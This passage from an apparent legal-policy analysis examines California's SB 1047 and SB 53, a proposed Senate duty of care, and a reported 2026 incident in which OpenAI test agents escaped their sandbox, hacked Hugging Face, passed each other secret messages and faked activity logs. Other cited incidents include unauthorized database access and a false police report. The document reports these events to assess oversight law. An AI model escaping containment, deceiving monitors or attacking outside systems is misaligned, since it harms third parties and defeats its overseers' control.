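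The phrase "targeting the development of AI models" describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 well, but does not naturally describe negligence law, which applies to everyone, so victims' ordinary lawsuits would probably survive. The freeze could still weaken those lawsuits, because if a state could not enforce its rules on safety plans, developers might stop publishing plans that went beyond the federal requirements. Victims would then have fewer promises to hold developers to.

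### The Senate's proposed duty of care

By September 2026, senators were discussing a bill much closer to SB 1047. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

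The Senate plan combines SB 1047's duty of care and its limit on dangerous releases, but gives the government more power. Under SB 1047, a developer would have decided for itself whether a release was safe, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that it was wrong. Under the Senate plan, the government could block the release, and the company would have to go to court to reverse the decision.

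Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. By mid-September the senators had not published a text, so the duty had no stated penalty and it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach.

The effect on ordinary lawsuits would depend on the wording of the clause that overrides state law. In 2002 the US Supreme Court let a family sue the maker of a boat engine even though federal law barred states from imposing their own safety "law or regulation" on boats, because the court did not read that phrase to include ordinary injury claims. In 2008 it blocked a patient's suit over a heart catheter because federal law barred different state "requirements" for medical devices, and the court held that the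 duties behind injury claims were requirements too. Federal regulators had reviewed and approved the catheter before sale. If the government tested AI models before release, developers could ask Congress for similar protection. A clause that used the word "requirements" could block the negligence suits that SB 1047 and all three state laws left alone.

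## The AI hacking incidents of 2026 as a test of the two designs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had left one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

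Most of the examples debated in 2024 involved a criminal who misused someone else's model. CalChamber had wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable, but in this case the developer was the only user. SB 53 had been in force since January.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

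Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident plainly did not apply, because the attack injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. It is less clear whether the fourth did, which covers a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

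Faked logs look like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The incident was reportable only if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could have argued that agents looking for the answers to a test posed no such risk. Snow's conclusion was defensible, but he gave it before METR and Redwood Research had published their evidence. Under Wiener's July 2025 draft of SB 53, the incident would probably have been reportable, because the draft covered deception without requiring proof of increased risk.

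A report would have added little to what the public learned about this attack, since it would have gone confidentially to the state and OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Reporting matters more for incidents that a company does not disclose. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

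### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI because he had cleared its 2025 corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports this, citing Politico. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

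The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on two older laws. One is the unfair competition law, which covers fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The other is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. He argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

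The court will have to decide whether the nuisance claim can rest on a risk to everyone when the known intrusions reached only a few organizations. California courts have accepted ambitious uses of nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last point, saying the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

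Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each misled customer or misleading message.

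The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, but some of the allegations resemble violations of it. For example, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, describes an allegation that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If OpenAI made the same promise in the framework it published under SB 53, breaking it would violate that law, so SB 53 may help the state even though it did not require a report.

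Four advocacy groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November for an injunction under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If so, damages after a disaster would protect the public poorly.

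The groups must show that they themselves lost money or property. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organization diverts to respond to an unlawful practice can count as such a loss.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the models

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". To test that claim, suppose Newsom had signed the bill as the Legislature passed it and it had taken effect in January 2025.

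According to KQED, OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. Both were probably covered models, since estimated training costs for the 2026 generation run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

OpenAI might have disputed how to count the computing power. Developers now train models in several stages, and SB 1047, unlike SB 53, did not specify whether later stages counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A court would probably have counted all the training, because the bill covered any model "trained using" enough computing power.

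The agents ran on experimental versions, which could have been covered models or derivatives of covered models. A version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for $10 million or less could have fallen into the gap that the drafting error left in the definition of a derivative. The state would then have argued that the original covered model had materially enabled the harm.

### Whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack to the state

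The attack fits two of SB 1047's descriptions of a safety incident: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of controls. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but only within the test, and the controls that should have kept them there failed.

The harder condition to meet was that the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. The state could have argued that hundreds of agents with advanced hacking skills were loose on the internet and could have reached a hospital or a power company. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were trying to get test answers and had no reason to attack infrastructure. It could also have argued that the attack only revealed an existing danger, and may even have reduced it by prompting better safeguards. The bill's wording gives that argument some support, because it required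 the incident itself to increase the risk.

If the attack qualified, the bill's 72-hour deadline would have run from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to Mission Local, it has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If its staff knew enough then to suspect a reportable incident, the deadline would have passed well before July. If they had overlooked the signs, the company could have said it had not yet "learned" the relevant facts.

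### Which duties applied during internal tests

Section 22603(a) of the bill, which contained the duties on security, shutdown and the safety protocol, made no exception for testing. The security duty was mainly about people who might steal or tamper with a model, so it does not fit an escape by the model itself very well. The section's broader duty fits better, because it required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A secure test environment and close monitoring are obvious measures against an attack by a model.

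OpenAI would have had only a weak argument that a lapse during later testing did not violate section 22603(a) because the section listed things to do "before beginning to initially train" a model. The same section required a yearly review of the protocol and continuing supervision of how employees followed it, which would make little sense if the duties ended when training began.

The duty to assess a model before use and the ban on dangerous uses, in sections 22603(b) and (c), are more favorable to OpenAI because both exempted "reasonable evaluation", and a test of hacking ability is plainly an evaluation. The exemption was sensible because a developer cannot find out what a model can do without running it.

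The state could have argued that this evaluation was unreasonable. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. That is a sound way to measure the models' full ability, but it makes the security of the test environment much more important. Bonta alleges that the environment was "flawed and exploitable" and that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. If a court had found the evaluation unreasonable, OpenAI would have lost the exemption. The state would still have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm to show that the company had broken the ban.

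### Whether the state could have won a penalty

The harm needed for a penalty might have been fairly easy to prove, because the bill set no minimum amount of harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A court would still have had to decide whether accessing or copying data is "theft or misappropriation of property" when the owner still has it, and whether compromising a company's servers counts as "harm to property".

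The violation would have been harder to prove. SB 1047's duties of care covered only critical harms, and this attack fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It resembled the bill's third kind of critical harm in everything but size, because a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that would probably have been a crime if a human had done it. The state's best argument would have been that containment too weak to protect Hugging Face would not have protected a water utility either.

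The bill's four factors for judging reasonable care would not all have favored the same side. Pusateri's point that every major lab faces the same problem would have helped OpenAI, because a court would have had to compare the company's protocol with those of similar developers. But the court would also have had to consider how faithfully OpenAI had followed its protocol, and Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

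The state would have had a simpler case if OpenAI's protocol had promised continuous monitoring and the company had not provided it. That failure would have violated the duty to implement the protocol as written, and the state would not have had to argue about critical harms. It would still have had to show that proper monitoring would have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The alleged warning signs in the preceding weeks would have been good evidence of that.

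For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $50 million. More than one model was involved, but the formula referred to "the covered model", so the court would have had to decide which model's training cost to use.

SB 1047 would have allowed an injunction without proof of harm, so Bonta could have asked for better containment as soon as he had evidence of a violation. He is now asking for similar orders under the older laws, but SB 1047 would have given him clearer rules to enforce and the right to see OpenAI's full protocol and audit reports on request.

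Wiener's claim is therefore right about the safety duties and the power to seek an injunction. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack or pay a penalty for it.

### The argument over the veto

Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake, arguing that governments plan for attacks on national security before they happen. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

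Nathan Calvin, who helped defend the bill in 2024 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, emphasized audits. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. They agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded, and OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. SB 1047 would have given an auditor the right to unredacted material and required it to assess the company's internal controls. That is an advantage, but audits were to be annual from 2026, so the first might not have been finished by July.

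It is much harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI already had a written safety framework in 2026, and SB 53 required large developers to follow the frameworks they published. If Bonta is right, the company failed to do what it had said it would, and a second law requiring a plan might have changed little. SB 1047's audits and larger penalties might have made the company more careful, but nobody can know whether they would have been enough to prevent the attack.

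The attack also weakens Newsom's argument that the bill focused on the wrong models, because a leading developer's most capable models carried it out. Smaller models may still prove dangerous.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that such criticism ignored SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Updating the law's definitions still requires a vote of the legislature. Wiener had told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong but that the work was not finished. He was running for Congress at the time, so he had a political reason to defend both his bills.

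Most of the eight members of Congress who had asked for the veto declined to comment to Mission Local or did not respond. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still wanted federal regulation and proposed an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. He blamed that method for the incident. In 2024 the members had called the concerns behind the bill hypothetical. Autonomous hacking is no longer hypothetical, although nothing like a mass-casualty attack has occurred. The members' case for federal action does not depend on the risks being hypothetical, but two years later Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

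### SB 53 in practice and proposals to strengthen it

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

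At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law does not require audits that could settle the question.

Bonta has been building up staff to do the checking. In November 2025, Cease, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026 he was setting up an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

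In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) regard SB 53 as a critical first step that should be followed by others. They find that once-hypothetical risks, such as models gaining unauthorized access to outside databases, are now documented. They conclude that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Basic choices remain open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

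Some of these writers had helped develop the approach they were assessing. Tino Cuéllar, for example, was one of the three experts Newsom appointed in 2024. Because these writers had reason to support SB 53, their concern about incident reporting carries more weight.

Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. On 3 September Wiener, Bores and other lawmakers called for frontier companies to slow AI development, which goes beyond anything in SB 1047. Six days later Newsom approved SB 813, which creates a voluntary system of outside assessment for developers. Of the proposals discussed since the summer, the US Senate's plan comes closest to restoring a duty of care, but it would also override state laws.

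California's legislators had little time to respond in 2026 because their session ended on 31 August, five days after OpenAI published its report on the attack. The next session opens on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill that restores audits or raises the penalties.
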